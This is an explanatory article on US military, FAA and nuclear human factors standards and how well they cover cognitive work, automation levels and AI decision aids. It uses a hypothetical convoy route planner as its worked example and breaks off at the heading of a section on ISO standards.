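# Human factors standards for cognitive work and the design of human-AI systems

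## Human engineering standards and cognitive work

Human engineering, also called human factors engineering or ergonomics, is the practice of designing equipment, software and work to suit what people can and cannot do. Its practitioners work out how far apart the switches on a panel should be, how loud an alarm has to be in a noisy cabin, how much a soldier can lift alone, and how many things one operator can track at once. They record much of what they learn in standards, which set uniform criteria or methods so that each project does not have to start from nothing. The best known is MIL-STD-1472, the US military's design standard for human engineering, which deals mostly with bodies, controls, displays and workspaces.

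Engineers wrote the early standards for equipment that did only what its operator made it do. Software now recommends, ranks and plans, so whoever specifies or approves the systems in which people work with it needs criteria for judgement and attention as well as for reach and legibility. Criteria for judgement and attention are harder to write and much harder to check.

### Physical and cognitive ergonomics

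Physical ergonomics concerns the body, including posture, reach, strength and the size of hatch that a person in arctic clothing can get through. Cognitive ergonomics concerns mental processes such as perception, memory, reasoning and decision-making, so it includes mental workload and how people use computers. The two often overlap. For example, a dial that is too small to read is a physical fault that can give an operator a wrong belief about the engine.

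Cognitive work consists mainly of noticing, interpreting, planning, deciding and coordinating. Air traffic controllers do it for most of a shift. A decision aid is software that filters, predicts, ranks or recommends while a person remains responsible for the decision. A joint human-AI system is one in which designers treat the people and the AI as one unit, and specify and test how well that unit performs. The idea already has some official standing. The statement of purpose in the Department of Defense's *Human Engineering* (2019), an edition of MIL-STD-1472, refers to integrating the human as part of the system.

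Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who has worked on AI and human performance since the 1980s, gave Federal News Network a practical reason in 2024 to look at the person and the AI system together. People benefit a lot from a system's recommendation when it is right, she said, but when it is wrong they are more likely to make a mistake than if they had received no recommendation. She added that advice biases the decision if it comes before a person has worked through the case, while a prompt at the end about things the person may have missed can help. She gave no error rates in the interview, so her remarks are evidence for the direction of the effect but not its size.

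In a hypothetical case, a military logistician has to supply several units, and an AI planner uses maps, vehicle data and stock records to propose a route and fuel load for each convoy. The logistician accepts, changes or rejects each proposal and is responsible for the result. An engineer has just phoned the logistician to warn that a certain bridge will not bear loaded trucks. The planner lacks this information and proposes a route across the bridge, which is sensible given its map. The planner has done well when judged alone, but whether the convoy arrives depends on whether the logistician checks the route closely enough to notice the bridge.

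### From cockpits to MIL-STD-1472

During the Second World War, well-trained pilots crashed aircraft that were in full working order. In 1943 Alphonse Chapanis, a lieutenant in the US Army, showed that much of this "pilot error" went away when designers replaced confusing cockpit controls with ones pilots could tell apart. In 1947 Paul Fitts and Richard Jones studied how best to arrange control knobs in the cockpit. In December 1951 the Army's Ordnance Corps set up a seven-person human engineering group at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, which grew into the Army's main laboratory for the subject.

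Military human engineering standards grew out of the missile programmes. *Human Engineering Design Criteria* (Chaikin, 1978) traces their apparent beginning to 1 August 1957, when the Air Force issued a set of criteria for use across its missile contracts. The Air Force turned a later version into MIL-STD-803 on 5 November 1959. The Army's own missile criteria became MIL-STD-1248 in January 1964. The Navy never produced a general standard, though engineers elsewhere borrowed from the two volumes it wrote for its Fleet Ballistic Missile. A Defense Department study of October 1965 proposed merging the Army and Air Force documents, and the result was MIL-STD-1472, dated 9 February 1968. It cited 51 sources, 39 of them from the older standards. The 1999 edition, *Human Engineering* (Department of Defense, 1999), had 219 pages, and the current edition (Department of Defense, 2020) has 456.

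### Who issues standards, and when one binds

The organizations that publish human factors standards differ in what they can require. The Department of Defense and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, write standards for what they buy. The FAA's *Human Factors Design Standard* (2016) is a reference for the agency's own specialists and its contractors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US reactors, publishes the guidelines its staff use to review control rooms. These guidelines are not law, but a plant owner who departs from them has to persuade the reviewers.

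Other standards come from private bodies. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards institutes. Its US member, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), approves standards that other organisations write, including a computer workstation standard from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. SAE International, an engineering society, writes standards for aerospace and vehicles. None of these bodies can force a company to comply, but a company is bound by their standards if it promises to follow them or works under a contract or regulation that includes them.

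Military standards are in much the same position. A few are mandatory because a law or regulation names them. The Department of Defense keeps a list of these, and its programme offices must use any that apply to their purchase. Other standards become binding when the buyer cites them in a contract. The buyer can rewrite, extract or eliminate requirements to fit the purchase, which the department calls tailoring. An office buying the route planner could cite the parts of MIL-STD-1472 on displays and software and leave out those on ladders and hatches.

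In the 1990s the US Department of Defense made its staff obtain a waiver before they could require a detailed military standard. Its *Document Waivers* explains that people had been citing standards automatically, which often raised costs and limited new technology. The department ended the waiver requirement with its 2014 standardization manual, but under *DoDI 4120.24* (2022) its components still turn to non-government standards as far as practicable before writing their own. Organisations can also adopt a standard voluntarily. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space programmes, has a task list for engineers, *Human Factors Engineering*, which calls for them to address every suitable requirement in MIL-STD-1472 and in the workstation standard.

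### Design criteria, processes and tests

The Department of Defense sorts its standards into five types, three of which matter for cognitive work. The other two are interface standards, which let one piece of equipment connect with another, and manufacturing process standards, which cover how to make things. The department discourages manufacturing process standards.

A design-criteria standard states properties that the finished product must have. The foreword to *MIL-STD-962D*, the Department of Defense's rulebook for writing military standards, gives human factors requirements as an example. For the route planner, a minimum character height in the route table would be a design criterion, and an inspector could check it on the delivered screen.

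A process standard, which the Pentagon calls a "standard practice", specifies the analysis, design and testing a developer must carry out. It might require the developer of the planner to interview working logisticians about how they choose routes before anyone designs a screen. An inspector checks this by looking at the record of the work. The persistent weakness of process standards is that a developer can complete every step and still deliver a poor product.

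Test method standards specify how to measure something. One for the planner might specify how to measure the time a logistician takes to notice a bad route, including how many people to test, how much training to give them and what to tell them beforehand. Such a standard doesn't set a pass mark, so the buyer may have to.

In the same foreword, the department tells its writers to state the result they want and, where possible, leave the method to the developer. That works well for character height, but the result is often harder to state for cognitive work, so buyers have more reason to rely on processes and tests. However, the Department of Defense does not allow a standard to demand reports or other data, so a buyer who wants to read what the logisticians said in those interviews has to order the report in the contract.

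In these documents, "shall" marks a binding requirement, while "should" and "may" mark provisions that a contractor can decline. A buyer can turn a "should" into a "shall" by rewriting the paragraph in the contract. The Department of Defense allows its standards writers to use "shall" only in the two sections that hold the general and detailed requirements. They may not substitute "must", and they use "will" only to state what the government intends to do. They must also avoid indefinite words such as "suitable" and "adequate", and give every measurement a limit or a tolerance.

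### Checking with a ruler, and checking without one

MIL-STD-803, the Air Force standard of 1959, called for "sufficient" clearance around indicator lights. The Air Force's January 1964 revision changed this to a minimum of three-quarters of an inch, as Chaikin records. Two inspectors who measure the same panel will now get nearly the same answer, and they can check the requirement from the drawings before any operator uses the equipment.

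The cognitive criterion "automated functions should be predictable" is a recommendation, but changing "should" to "shall" would not make it much easier to inspect, because "predictable" is too vague. An inspector needs to know who must make the predictions, since a logistician with ten years' experience may foresee what a newcomer cannot. The inspector also needs to know what they must predict, such as which road an automated planner will choose or whether it will change the whole plan when one road closes, and how often they must be right.

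Suppose a reviewer answers all those questions and devises a test. One trained logistician sees 30 situations and, before the planner responds to each, predicts whether it will reroute the convoy. The pass mark is 27 correct predictions, or 90% (again, illustrative figures). A logistician whose long-run accuracy is exactly 90% would still score below 27 in about a third of such tests by chance. Using more people and more situations would reduce that error but make the test more expensive, and someone could still object that the situations were too easy. Checking a physical dimension with a ruler raises very few of these problems.

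Binding requirements can have the same problem. The Department of Defense's 1999 edition of MIL-STD-1472 requires that workload and mental processing demands shall not exceed operators' capabilities. The requirement gives no measure of mental processing and no figure for capability, so two honest reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

Some physical criteria are vague, and some of the precise ones are not well founded. The 1974 edition of MIL-STD-1472 required "handles or other suitable means" of carrying any unit that the designer meant to be removable. Chaikin pointed out that one designer could apply this only to units that crews swap for a replacement, and another to anything that comes off. He found an earlier version of the rule in the Army's standard, which recommended handles on assemblies weighing more than ten pounds, a limit that designers could check.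 He also traced many of the figures for knobs and levers to a 1956 guide, which warned in capital letters that most of its values rested on its authors' judgement and observation rather than on published research. Chaikin thought the figures had stood up well, but he saw no sense in rejecting a control that took 31 pounds of force because the standard allowed 30.

A number makes a criterion checkable but not necessarily right, and many useful numbers began as the opinion of experienced people. Somebody could set a number for "predictable", as the Air Force did for "sufficient", and there is a fair case for trying. However, a panel dimension of three-quarters of an inch stays the same whoever uses the panel, while predictability depends on the person as well as the software. It can change when the developer updates the planner or when a new logistician takes over. A figure for predictability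 therefore means little unless the requirement also names the users, the situations and the software version.

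## What the US military design standard requires

MIL-STD-1472 has hundreds of criteria that an inspector can check on the finished product, and a few about thinking that are as hard to check as a requirement that a system be "predictable". The Department of Defense issued the current edition, MIL-STD-1472H, on 15 September 2020. It covers military systems, subsystems, equipment and facilities, so the same document applies to a truck cab and to planning software on a laptop. General requirements come first and apply to almost any product. Detailed requirements follow in numbered chapters, including 5.1 on controls, 5.3 on sound and speech, and 5.17 on information systems, which mostly means software with a screen.

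### Criteria with numbers

Anyone buying the route planner would spend most of their time in chapter 5.17. Astro UXDS's *MIL-STD-1472 Compliance* (2022), in which the developers of a library of screen components for space software grade their own product, reproduces the chapter paragraph by paragraph. These are some of its measurable criteria:

| What the evaluator measures | Limit | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
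| Height of letters and symbols, seen from the greatest expected distance | At least 10 minutes of arc | Shall |
| The same, preferred value | At least 15 minutes of arc | Should |
| The same, for a user in a protective mask | At least 20 minutes of arc | Shall |
| Number of colours that stand for different categories | No more than 11 | Shall |
| Flashing symbols | No more than two rates, between 0.8 and 5 flashes a second and at least 2 apart | Shall |
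| Contrast of text up to 14 points in daylight or artificial light | Above 4.5 to 1 | Should |
| Delay before an error message, once the software detects the error | 0.2 seconds | Shall |

A minute of arc is a sixtieth of a degree. The standard sets character height as an angle because a letter that is easy to read at arm's length may be illegible from across a room. It also gives the angles in milliradians, which can be multiplied by the viewing distance in metres to get the height in millimetres. Ten minutes of arc is 2.9 milliradians, so a logistician who sits 0.6 metres from the screen needs characters at least 1.7 millimetres high. If a supervisor also reads the route table from 1.5 metres, the minimum rises to about 4.4 millimetres. (These distances are illustrative.) An evaluator can check the height with a ruler after deciding who will be reading the screen.

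The maximum response times depend on whether the buyer classes the system as critical. For critical systems, such as fire control and command and control, the standard allows 0.2 seconds for a typed character to appear, 2 seconds for a simple query, and 10 seconds for a complex query that needs seldom-used calculations and returns a graphic. A route drawn on a map seems to belong with the complex queries. Non-critical systems may be slower. A planner that took, say, 40 seconds would therefore fail if the buyer classed it as critical but might pass if not.

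Either way, it must not be slower than the equivalent system that it replaces. An AI planner could have trouble meeting this requirement, since the old software may have returned a poor route in five seconds. Whether the two systems are "equivalent" is debatable, and the buyer would do well to settle that before testing starts. The standard also requires an on-screen message when processing will take more than one second and a progress indicator when the delay exceeds ten seconds.

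### How an evaluator checks compliance

The usual way to check a design against the standard is to make a checklist with one line for each numbered paragraph and record a verdict on every line. Astro's developers did this for version 7 of their library in September 2022. Of the lines with a verdict, roughly 250 are marked compliant, 48 non-compliant and 180 not applicable.

Astro's developers explain that whoever builds an application from their components is responsible for many of the lines marked "not applicable". Character height is one of them, because it depends on viewing distance, which a component library doesn't have. A company that built the route planner with Astro could not use Astro's audit as evidence that the planner complies. It would have to check the 180 lines itself, and probably many of the 250 as well, since a developer can combine compliant buttons into a confusing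 screen.

The 48 failures also need careful interpretation. Thirty-one concern a "shall", twelve a "should" and three a "may", while the other two lines have none of these verbs. One of the "may" paragraphs permits designers to underline unusual values, and a product that underlines nothing has not violated it. The three "may" lines are therefore not failures in the ordinary sense, and comparing two products by their totals would mix broken requirements with unused options.

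A person could find nearly all of the failures by looking at the screen or measuring it. Astro lacked right-click menus and keyboard shortcuts, and the colour difference between its symbols and their backgrounds, which the standard defines with a formula, was smaller than required.

Astro's verdicts on mental work are less convincing. Its developers marked the component library compliant with one paragraph that requires interfaces to be compatible with people's work and cognitive processes, and with another that requires information to be clear enough for the user to perform the intended mission. They gave no evidence for either verdict, and it is hard to see what evidence they could have given, because a component library has no particular users and no mission. An outside evaluator might have been stricter than a company grading its own product, but would have had no better way to measure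 compliance, because neither paragraph contains a formula like the one that made it possible for Astro to fail the colour rule.

### How much of the standard is physical

People often describe MIL-STD-1472 as a standard for bodies and hardware. One way to test this is to count its chapters by subject, assigning each chapter to the one subject its title names. The 1999 edition from the Department of Defense has fifteen chapters of detailed requirements.

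Nine chapters cover the body, the workplace and their hazards: body size, workspace, environment, maintenance, remote handling, small equipment, ground and shipboard vehicles, safety, and aircraft compartments. Five cover the hardware that carries signals between person and machine: controls, visual displays, audio displays, labels, and the matching of controls to displays. One covers the user-computer interface. Decisions, planning and workload do not appear in any chapter title.

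The rule is crude, because a chapter on visual displays is partly about perception and because short and long chapters count the same. But even if all five signal chapters were counted as cognitive, nine of the fifteen chapters would still be physical. The documents that the 2020 edition refers to also suggest a physical emphasis. The catalogue entry for the Department of Defense standard lists workplace safety regulations, exposure limits for hazardous substances and at least eight individually numbered paint colours.

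If the 2020 edition has requirements for mental work, they should be in chapter 5.17. The table sorts the chapter's 32 subsections by what an evaluator must examine to check their requirements.

| Subject | Subsections | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance and arrangement of information | 16 | Text, tables, graphs, colour, flashing, symbols |
| Commands and data entry | 7 | Menus, forms, cursors, windows |
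| Messages, help and errors | 5 | Prompts, feedback, error messages |
| Several users, and special displays | 2 | Simultaneous access, maps |
| General rules | 1 | Compatibility with cognitive processes |
| Automated systems | 1 | A cross-reference to 5.12.3 |

The software chapter deals with reading, searching and typing, which are mental activities, but it has very little on the harder mental work of weighing a recommendation or working out what a situation means. Its subsection on displays for automated systems contains only a reference to another chapter.

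### What it contains on mental work

The broadest rule, already quoted from the 1999 edition, is that workload and mental processing demands shall not exceed operators' capabilities. The Department of Defense's 1996 edition includes a neighbouring rule that forbids controls and displays more complex or precise than the operator can handle. It lists the relevant abilities as seeing display detail, manual dexterity, coordination and reaction time, all of which a tester can measure. The standard lists no abilities for mental processing, so a tester has to choose which ones to measure.

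Some narrower rules in the 2020 edition work better. Data entry must minimise the load on the user's memory. Prompts must not require users to memorise a long sequence or look up a separate written procedure. Information must arrive in a form the user can apply directly, without converting units or doing arithmetic. These rules are based on what psychologists know about the limits of memory and attention, and an evaluator can check them by going through the task and noting each time the user must remember or calculate something. If the planner gave fuel in litres and the depot issued it in gallons, the logistician would have to convert every figure and the planner would fail the check.

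The standard also covers modes, which are states of the software in which the same action can have different effects. People who lose track of the mode make errors that look baffling afterwards. The system must make information about operational modes and availability accessible to the user, but it may supply that information on request instead of always displaying it. The rule for "special modes" is stricter, and the system must show which one is active. Suppose the planner has one mode that minimises fuel use and another that minimises exposure to attack. A developer could argue that neither is special and put the mode on a settings page, where a logistician who took over mid-shift might never see it.

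The Department of Defense's *Human Engineering Design Criteria for Military Systems, Equipment and Facilities* (1989) has a general paragraph on function allocation, the choice of which jobs go to people and which to machines. Designers must divide functions among personnel, equipment and combinations of the two to achieve the required precision, speed, safety and reliability, with as few people and as little skill as possible and at reasonable cost. These aims are sensible for a gun mount or a radar, but they give little help when a person and a machine can both do the job and sometimes disagree, as the logistician and the planner will. Minimizing skill may even be counterproductive, because the logistician needs skill to catch the planner's mistakes.

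Two rules in chapter 5.17 come close to covering decision aids. The first recommends that software correct a user's errors automatically only where the error has a single solution, the user can see the correction, and the user can turn the feature off. These are good conditions for any machine that acts on a person's behalf, but the rule applies them to slips such as typing errors, and a decision such as choosing a supply route hardly ever has a single solution.

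The other rule concerns default values, the entries that software fills in before the user does anything. To reduce workload, the standard requires defaults wherever feasible, and the user must be able to accept one with a single keystroke. That is reasonable for today's date, but a developer could fairly treat a fuel load that the planner has calculated and placed in a form as a default too, since the user did not enter it. Endsley warned that advice biases people when it comes before they have worked through the case. A developer who followed the default rule to the letter would put the advice first and make it as easy as possible to accept.

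The chapter's long subsection on errors deals almost entirely with the user's errors, which reflects an assumption from the time when computers did only what people told them. The software must check entries for valid values, describe mistakes in plain and neutral terms, explain how to recover, and require the user to confirm any irreversible action. If it rejects an entry, it must give the reason. Nothing in the subsection requires the software to help the user find mistakes in the software's own output. Under these rules, the planner would have to tell the logistician why it refused a badly typed grid reference, but not why it chose a road.

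The automation paragraphs in 5.12.3 of the 2012 edition include the rule "Automated systems shall prevent the removal of the user from the command role." The FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of that agency's design standard, has a rule with the same wording and credits it to a 1997 work by Billings. The 2020 edition of the military standard still refers readers to 5.12.3 for automated system displays, so the section survived the revision. The rule is binding, and it plainly forbids an automated planner from dispatching convoys without asking anyone. It is much less clear about a logistician who has the authority to refuse every route but in practice accepts 99 out of 100 within a few seconds. Evaluators could disagree about whether that person or the planner is in command.

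The design standard does not mention decision support directly, but *MIL-STD-46855A*, its companion standard on the human engineering process, requires decision support to be "adequate".

### Revisions since 1989

The standard has grown a great deal, though not steadily. Revision D replaced the 1981 edition in 1989, and the Department of Defense amended it three times before issuing revision E in October 1996. Revision F followed in August 1999. The next edition did not appear until January 2012, more than twelve years later, with only a single notice in December 2003 in between. During that gap, software took over much of the work that panels of switches used to do.

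In the foreword to the 1999 edition, the department acknowledged that the software chapter gave only basic criteria for user-computer interfaces and that it had not updated them for that edition. Designers of military software were still using that chapter in 2010.

The standard changed substantially with Revision G in 2012. *Design Criteria Standard, Human Engineering* (2012) has 381 pages, 162 more than the 1999 edition. The HFES Bulletin, the newsletter of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reported the change in *U.S. Department of Defense Publishes Major Revision to Human Engineering Standard*. The record of that issue also includes a notice for a talk by the engineering psychologist Gavan Lintern on the need to take full account of cognitive work when organisations acquire and design modern systems of people and technology. A corrected version of G from January 2019 has 395 pages,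 according to the Department of Defense catalogue entry, and Revision H added about 60 more in 2020.

The rule on response times shows how H changed G. In G, one paragraph set maximum times for "real-time" systems, allowed other systems to be slower, and required the message about processing. H splits this content into four numbered paragraphs, so an evaluator can pass a system on one and fail it on another. H also replaces "real-time" with "critical". To an engineer, a real-time system must respond within a fixed deadline, so a route planner hardly qualifies. It could be critical, though, so this small change in wording may have brought it under the limits.

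Revision H is still the newest edition in the 2026 listings. It came out two years before ChatGPT, and its chapter on information systems has criteria for chat windows in which people type to one another. It recommends that the sender receive confirmation when the other person has seen a message.

### The route planner under the standard

If the buyer puts all of chapter 5.17 in the contract and the developer complies in full, the logistician will have a good screen. The characters are large enough, the fuel column shows its units, and critical figures stay visible when the table scrolls. The map shows its current scale and, where applicable, its accuracy. If the logistician has to both read an exact fuel load and compare several convoys, the screen shows numbers and bars. Figures appear only to the precision that the decision needs, so a load of 4,187.3 litres, for example, becomes 4,200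 if the pumps measure to the nearest hundred.

The logistician can also use the planner without much trouble. It responds visibly to every input and lets the user abandon a long calculation, stop a process partway, or go back a step. Two people can use the planner at once without interfering with each other's work, except where survival of the mission may depend on one of them taking over. When the shift changes, the incoming logistician can see how the alarms are set. These features help, and plenty of working software lacks several of them.

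Now the engineer telephones about the bridge. The planner has no information about the call and proposes the route across the bridge. An evaluator using the checklist at that moment would find very little to mark as a failure. The standard requires highlighting when a display shows critical or abnormal data, but the planner's map shows the bridge as normal. The rule about display accuracy concerns the map, which can show the bridge's position to the metre even if the bridge will not hold a truck. Nothing in chapter 5.17 requires the planner to show how old its bridge data are, or how its route would change without this bridge.

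A strict evaluator could still cite the rule that information must be clear enough for the user to perform the intended mission, and reasonably argue that a screen fails if it hides the load limits on which a route depends. The developer could reasonably reply that the load limits are two clicks away and that the rule does not mention them. Another paragraph recommends that the interface minimise conditions that contribute to human error, but does not require it.

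The logistician also needs a way to pass on what the engineer said. Chapter 5.17 regulates in great detail how a person fills in a form, including where the labels go, but it does not require a form for this purpose. A planner that let the logistician accept or reject a route but not mark a bridge as unsafe could meet every requirement. It might then propose the same bridge for the next convoy.

One paragraph does set a requirement for the person and the software together. The time someone needs to complete a standard time-sensitive action accurately, including the system's response time, must not exceed the time on the existing or earlier system. An evaluator would have to time logisticians on both systems, which makes this the closest the chapter comes to a test of joint performance. The planning software would pass easily. If planning a convoy by hand takes 45 minutes and approving a proposed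 route takes two (both figures are illustrative), the software passes whether or not anyone checked the bridge. The word "accurately" could prevent this, but only if the buyer defines an accurate approval and includes some bad routes in the trials.

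## What aviation, nuclear and international standards say about automation and mental work

Standards for air traffic control and nuclear power cover automation in much more detail than MIL-STD-1472 does. They contain dozens of rules on how software should advise people, give reasons and behave when it fails. Most of these rules are recommendations and many are decades old, but they are the best evidence that human factors standards do address thinking.

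### The FAA's chapter on automation

The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Human Factors Design Standard* has 753 pages, according to a catalogue entry. About 21 of them cover automation and contain 178 rules on matters such as trust, monitoring, decision aids and training. In July 2021, Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz of the Volpe Center, a US Department of Transportation research centre, proposed a replacement chapter of 100 rules in *Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)*, written for the FAA.

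A typical rule in either version has a short title, a one-sentence requirement and the name of its source. Many also have a paragraph explaining the reasoning. In 2016, the Federal Aviation Administration limited each rule to a single "should" or "shall" at the request of its acquisition offices. A rule can still contain several requirements, such as the rule on when to use decision aids, which has seven lettered parts.

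### Ten levels of automation

The Volpe draft opens with a scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The scale, which the FAA had already printed in 2003, ranks systems by how much they do without a person. The table below numbers the levels in the usual way, and its right-hand column applies each level to the route planner.

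| Level | What the system does | The route planner at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Acts with no human involvement | Dispatches convoys by itself |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it judges a report necessary | Dispatches, and reports only what it judges important |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Dispatches, and keeps a log for anyone who looks |
| 7 | Acts, then reports | Dispatches, then notifies the logistician |
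| 6 | Acts unless a person vetoes in time | Dispatches in five minutes unless stopped |
| 5 | Acts once a person approves | Dispatches when the logistician clicks "accept" |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Proposes one route; the logistician writes the order |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Proposes three routes |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | Lists every passable route |
| 1 | Offers no help | Is switched off |

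The scale is useful in a specification because it makes the buyer decide what a click does. If "accept" sends the order to the drivers, the planner is at level 5. If the logistician still has to write the order, the planner is at level 4, and writing the order gives the logistician a second chance to notice the bridge. When the logistician is busy on the phone, the trucks wait for approval at level 5 but leave without it at level 6.

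The scale does not measure how carefully the person checks, so a logistician who approves routes unread is at the same level 5 as one who studies each route. It also combines several things in one number. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), levels of automation vary along three dimensions: gathering and combining information, choosing a decision or action, and carrying it out. The planner might gather all the road data by itself, propose one route and be unable to dispatch anything. A buyer who wrote "level 4" in the contract would have specified how the planner proposes routes but not how it handles the road data, where the trouble with the bridge begins.

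The 2016 chapter includes a rule that automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred option (level 4) for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. The Volpe draft prints the scale but leaves out this rule. It keeps two others on dividing the work, which recommend automating only what machines do well and giving people the tasks that need flexibility. The first of these comes from a 1998 work on aircraft maintenance, and machines now do many more things well.

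### When to use a decision aid

Both versions list reasons to use a decision aid. It can help people cope with too much information, speed up slow work, make up for the limits of memory, and combine many criteria or calculations. Both also list five situations in which designers should avoid one:

- the solution is obvious
- one option clearly beats the rest
- there is too little time to act on a decision
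- the user has no authority to decide
- the task is one in which people excel, such as adapting to a new situation

Planning routes for several convoys at once is well suited to an aid because it involves a lot of data and arithmetic. But the engineer's phone call about the bridge creates a new situation, which is one of the listed reasons against using an aid. The same planner can therefore go from a good choice to a poor one within an hour. The rules apply to types of task and do not cover an aid that suits a task on most days but fails on the others.

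Experimental evidence supports that worry. Cardosi and colleagues summarise a 2005 study in which Metzger and Parasuraman gave air traffic controllers a tool that detected conflicts between aircraft. The controllers performed better and had less mental workload while the tool was reliable. When the tool was imperfect, they were better at detecting a particular conflict without it.

The chapter recommends that aids "assist, rather than replace, human decision makers" by supplying data for a judgement instead of commands. Users should be able to decide when and how to use an aid and, where it has several strategies, choose which one it follows. Other rules in the same subsection work against this by recommending that an aid reduce the number of options and rank those that remain, which steers users towards the top option without commanding them to choose it.

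The draft's bibliography reproduces 20 guidelines that Endsley published in 2017, which include firmer advice on this point than the draft's own rules. One advises against automating the decision part of a task unless the automation is highly reliable. Another favours software that points out problems in a person's plan or lets the person try out "what if" cases. The draft has no rule matching either guideline, though it credits Endsley for two rules on letting users see and understand what automation is doing.

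### Reasons and uncertainty

The FAA recommends something that MIL-STD-1472 leaves out, which is that software explain its own choices. In the 2016 edition a decision aid should show how certain its analysis is and give the rationale for that estimate. The draft extends this to a rationale for the recommendation itself, such as the information behind it or the fact that some required information was unavailable. That is a real improvement. A logistician can do little with "92% confident", but can do a lot with "assumes the bridge carries 40 tonnes". (Both examples are illustrative.)

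Several neighbouring rules support this one. An aid should alert the user when a problem is beyond its capability. When it works from processed data, the user should be able to reach the original data. It should also make users aware of what information and rules it uses to pick an answer. The planner's problem closely matches the discussion under that last rule, which explains that an aid often lacks something a person would consider, such as the weather, and that a user who doesn't know this may trust it too much. Under the draft, training must supply this information if the software does not.

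Users need access to the data to check a recommendation, but a developer can follow all of these rules without anyone reading the result. The draft notes that users may prefer to see the rationale only on request, and it lets designers put less critical data behind a click. Opening the page may not help either. In a 2012 experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, cited by Cardosi and colleagues, some of the people who followed a faulty aid had looked at all the system readings that contradicted it, but only one of them could correctly report afterwards what those readings had shown.

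### Override, modes and failure

Override is one of the few subjects on which the chapter uses "shall". Where a control is critical to the system's integrity, users must have a backup and a way to override the automation. The information they need to override it must be easy to reach. The 2016 wording also covers systems on which lives depend, but the draft drops that phrase. Under the draft, the developer of the route planner could argue that its controls are not critical to the system's integrity because the system keeps running whichever road the trucks take. That argument would fail under the 2016 wording because drivers' lives depend on the route.

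The FAA is stricter about modes than the US military, which accepts information on request for most of them. The Volpe draft recommends making the current mode highly conspicuous, and it requires a clear indication when a mode change alters what the controls, displays or automation do. It also recommends that the system explain how a new mode changes the user's responsibilities and ask for confirmation before a change with serious consequences. If the contract included these rules, a logistician taking over mid-shift would see at once which mode the planner was in.

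"Graceful degradation" means that when a system loses some of its abilities, it gets worse in a controlled way instead of collapsing. An automated system must inform the user when it fails or degrades. It should also identify the cause, keep the damage from spreading and recover normal operation. The draft lists eleven techniques, including isolating components so that one failure does not cause another, independent monitors, and backups that do the same job less well. Its example of a backup is radar, which can take over if the system that aircraft use to broadcast their positions fails.

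In this invented case, a good design for the planner under these rules might warn that the road data stopped updating at noon, continue with the old data, and mark every route that depends on them. The rules help much less with the bridge, because the software is running normally with a wrong load rating.

### What the draft moved out

The draft is shorter than the 2016 chapter partly because about 45 rules were set aside for other documents. Those rules are meant for a revision of the FAA's process standard and for guidance on operational testing, alarms, training, maintenance and human-automation teaming, in which a person and a machine depend on each other's actions and must coordinate them.

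The training rules include teaching users when to question the automation and how to recognise automation bias, the errors people make because they follow a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking. The testing rules include a requirement to test new automation with representative users before it enters service. The teaming material requires each element of a human-machine system to know what the others intend, and it includes rules for adaptive automation, which takes on more or less of the work as the situation changes. The process standard contains a rule against more than 20 minutes of pure monitoring at a stretch.

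This sorting is reasonable because nobody can tell from inspecting a screen whether its users had training. The FAA process standard describes the human factors work that vendors do during an acquisition and comes with contract language, so a rule about involving users in design fits there. However, a rule meant for a new document does not apply to anyone until that document is published.

About as many rules again are removed and not moved elsewhere, though parts of some survive in other rules. One, shared with the US military standard, is that automation must leave the user in command. Another recommends making automated and non-automated cues equally prominent, so that people look for evidence on both sides before they act. The command rule may have been judged too vague to check, which would be a reasonable objection, but it was also the chapter's only binding sentence about who is in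 charge.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not appear to have adopted the draft, so none of this has taken effect. In August 2026 the agency's page for the standard still listed the 2016 edition as the one to cite. An FAA contract that cites the standard therefore still incorporates the command rule and the rules on training, testing and teaming.

The separate guidance on teaming does not seem to have appeared either. The closest match is a project on AI in air traffic control, which the Transportation Research Board (TRB) lists as *Human Factors Guidance for the Design, Implementation and Evaluation of AI/ML*. According to the record, the FAA is paying Ohio State University $913,453 for a practical document covering roles, responsibilities, interface design and evaluation. Philip Smith, Nadine Sarter and Emilie Roth lead the work, which began in December 2022 and was due in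 December 2024. The record lists the project as active and gives no completion date.

In the meantime, FAA staff can consult the *Air Traffic Control Decision Support Tool Design and Implementation Handbook* (Woroch and Zingale, 2019). Its third section reviews research on teamwork between people and automation. The handbook draws on published studies, experiments with novices and workshops with six controllers. These are reasonable support for advice, but the handbook does not set requirements.

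### Nuclear control rooms

Many of the FAA's rules come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Ten of the draft's 27 rules on decision aids cite the NRC's NUREG-0700 guidelines, including the rules on giving a rationale and showing uncertainty. The draft uses the third revision, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara and Fleger, 2020). A fourth revision came out under the same title in January 2026 (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026).

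NUREG-0700 has 15 sections, which range from displays and alarms to computer-based procedures, workstations and maintenance. Section 9 covers automation systems, and section 14 covers what operators need when their displays or control equipment are degraded. The 2026 revision adds a section on how the displays and controls work together to support the crew. It does not list automation among the subjects it updates, so the automation guidance is essentially unchanged from 2020.

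The guidelines for degraded conditions are better supported than many rules in this field. NRC researchers based them on experiments, plant operating experience, records of digital control failures and earlier standards, then sent the draft for peer review. The 2020 revision incorporated the reviewed guidelines.

NRC staff compare a plant's interfaces with NUREG-0700 when they review an application, although the document is not law. They can also apply it to a plant's own style guide before anyone builds the screens. A companion document, NUREG-0711, covers the applicant's whole human factors programme in twelve elements, including the division of functions between people and machines, task analysis, staffing and training. The NRC therefore reviews the work behind the design as well as the design itself, which makes it harder for an applicant to pass with a good-looking screen and no analysis.

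An NRC report on adaptive automation found the two NRC documents good enough for reviewing how operators monitor such systems and detect their failures, but insufficient in many other areas, including what should trigger a change in the division of work. Volpe also set aside adaptive automation, among other material, for teaming guidance, so the rules in both industries are least developed where the machine's role changes during the job.

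### The ISO standards

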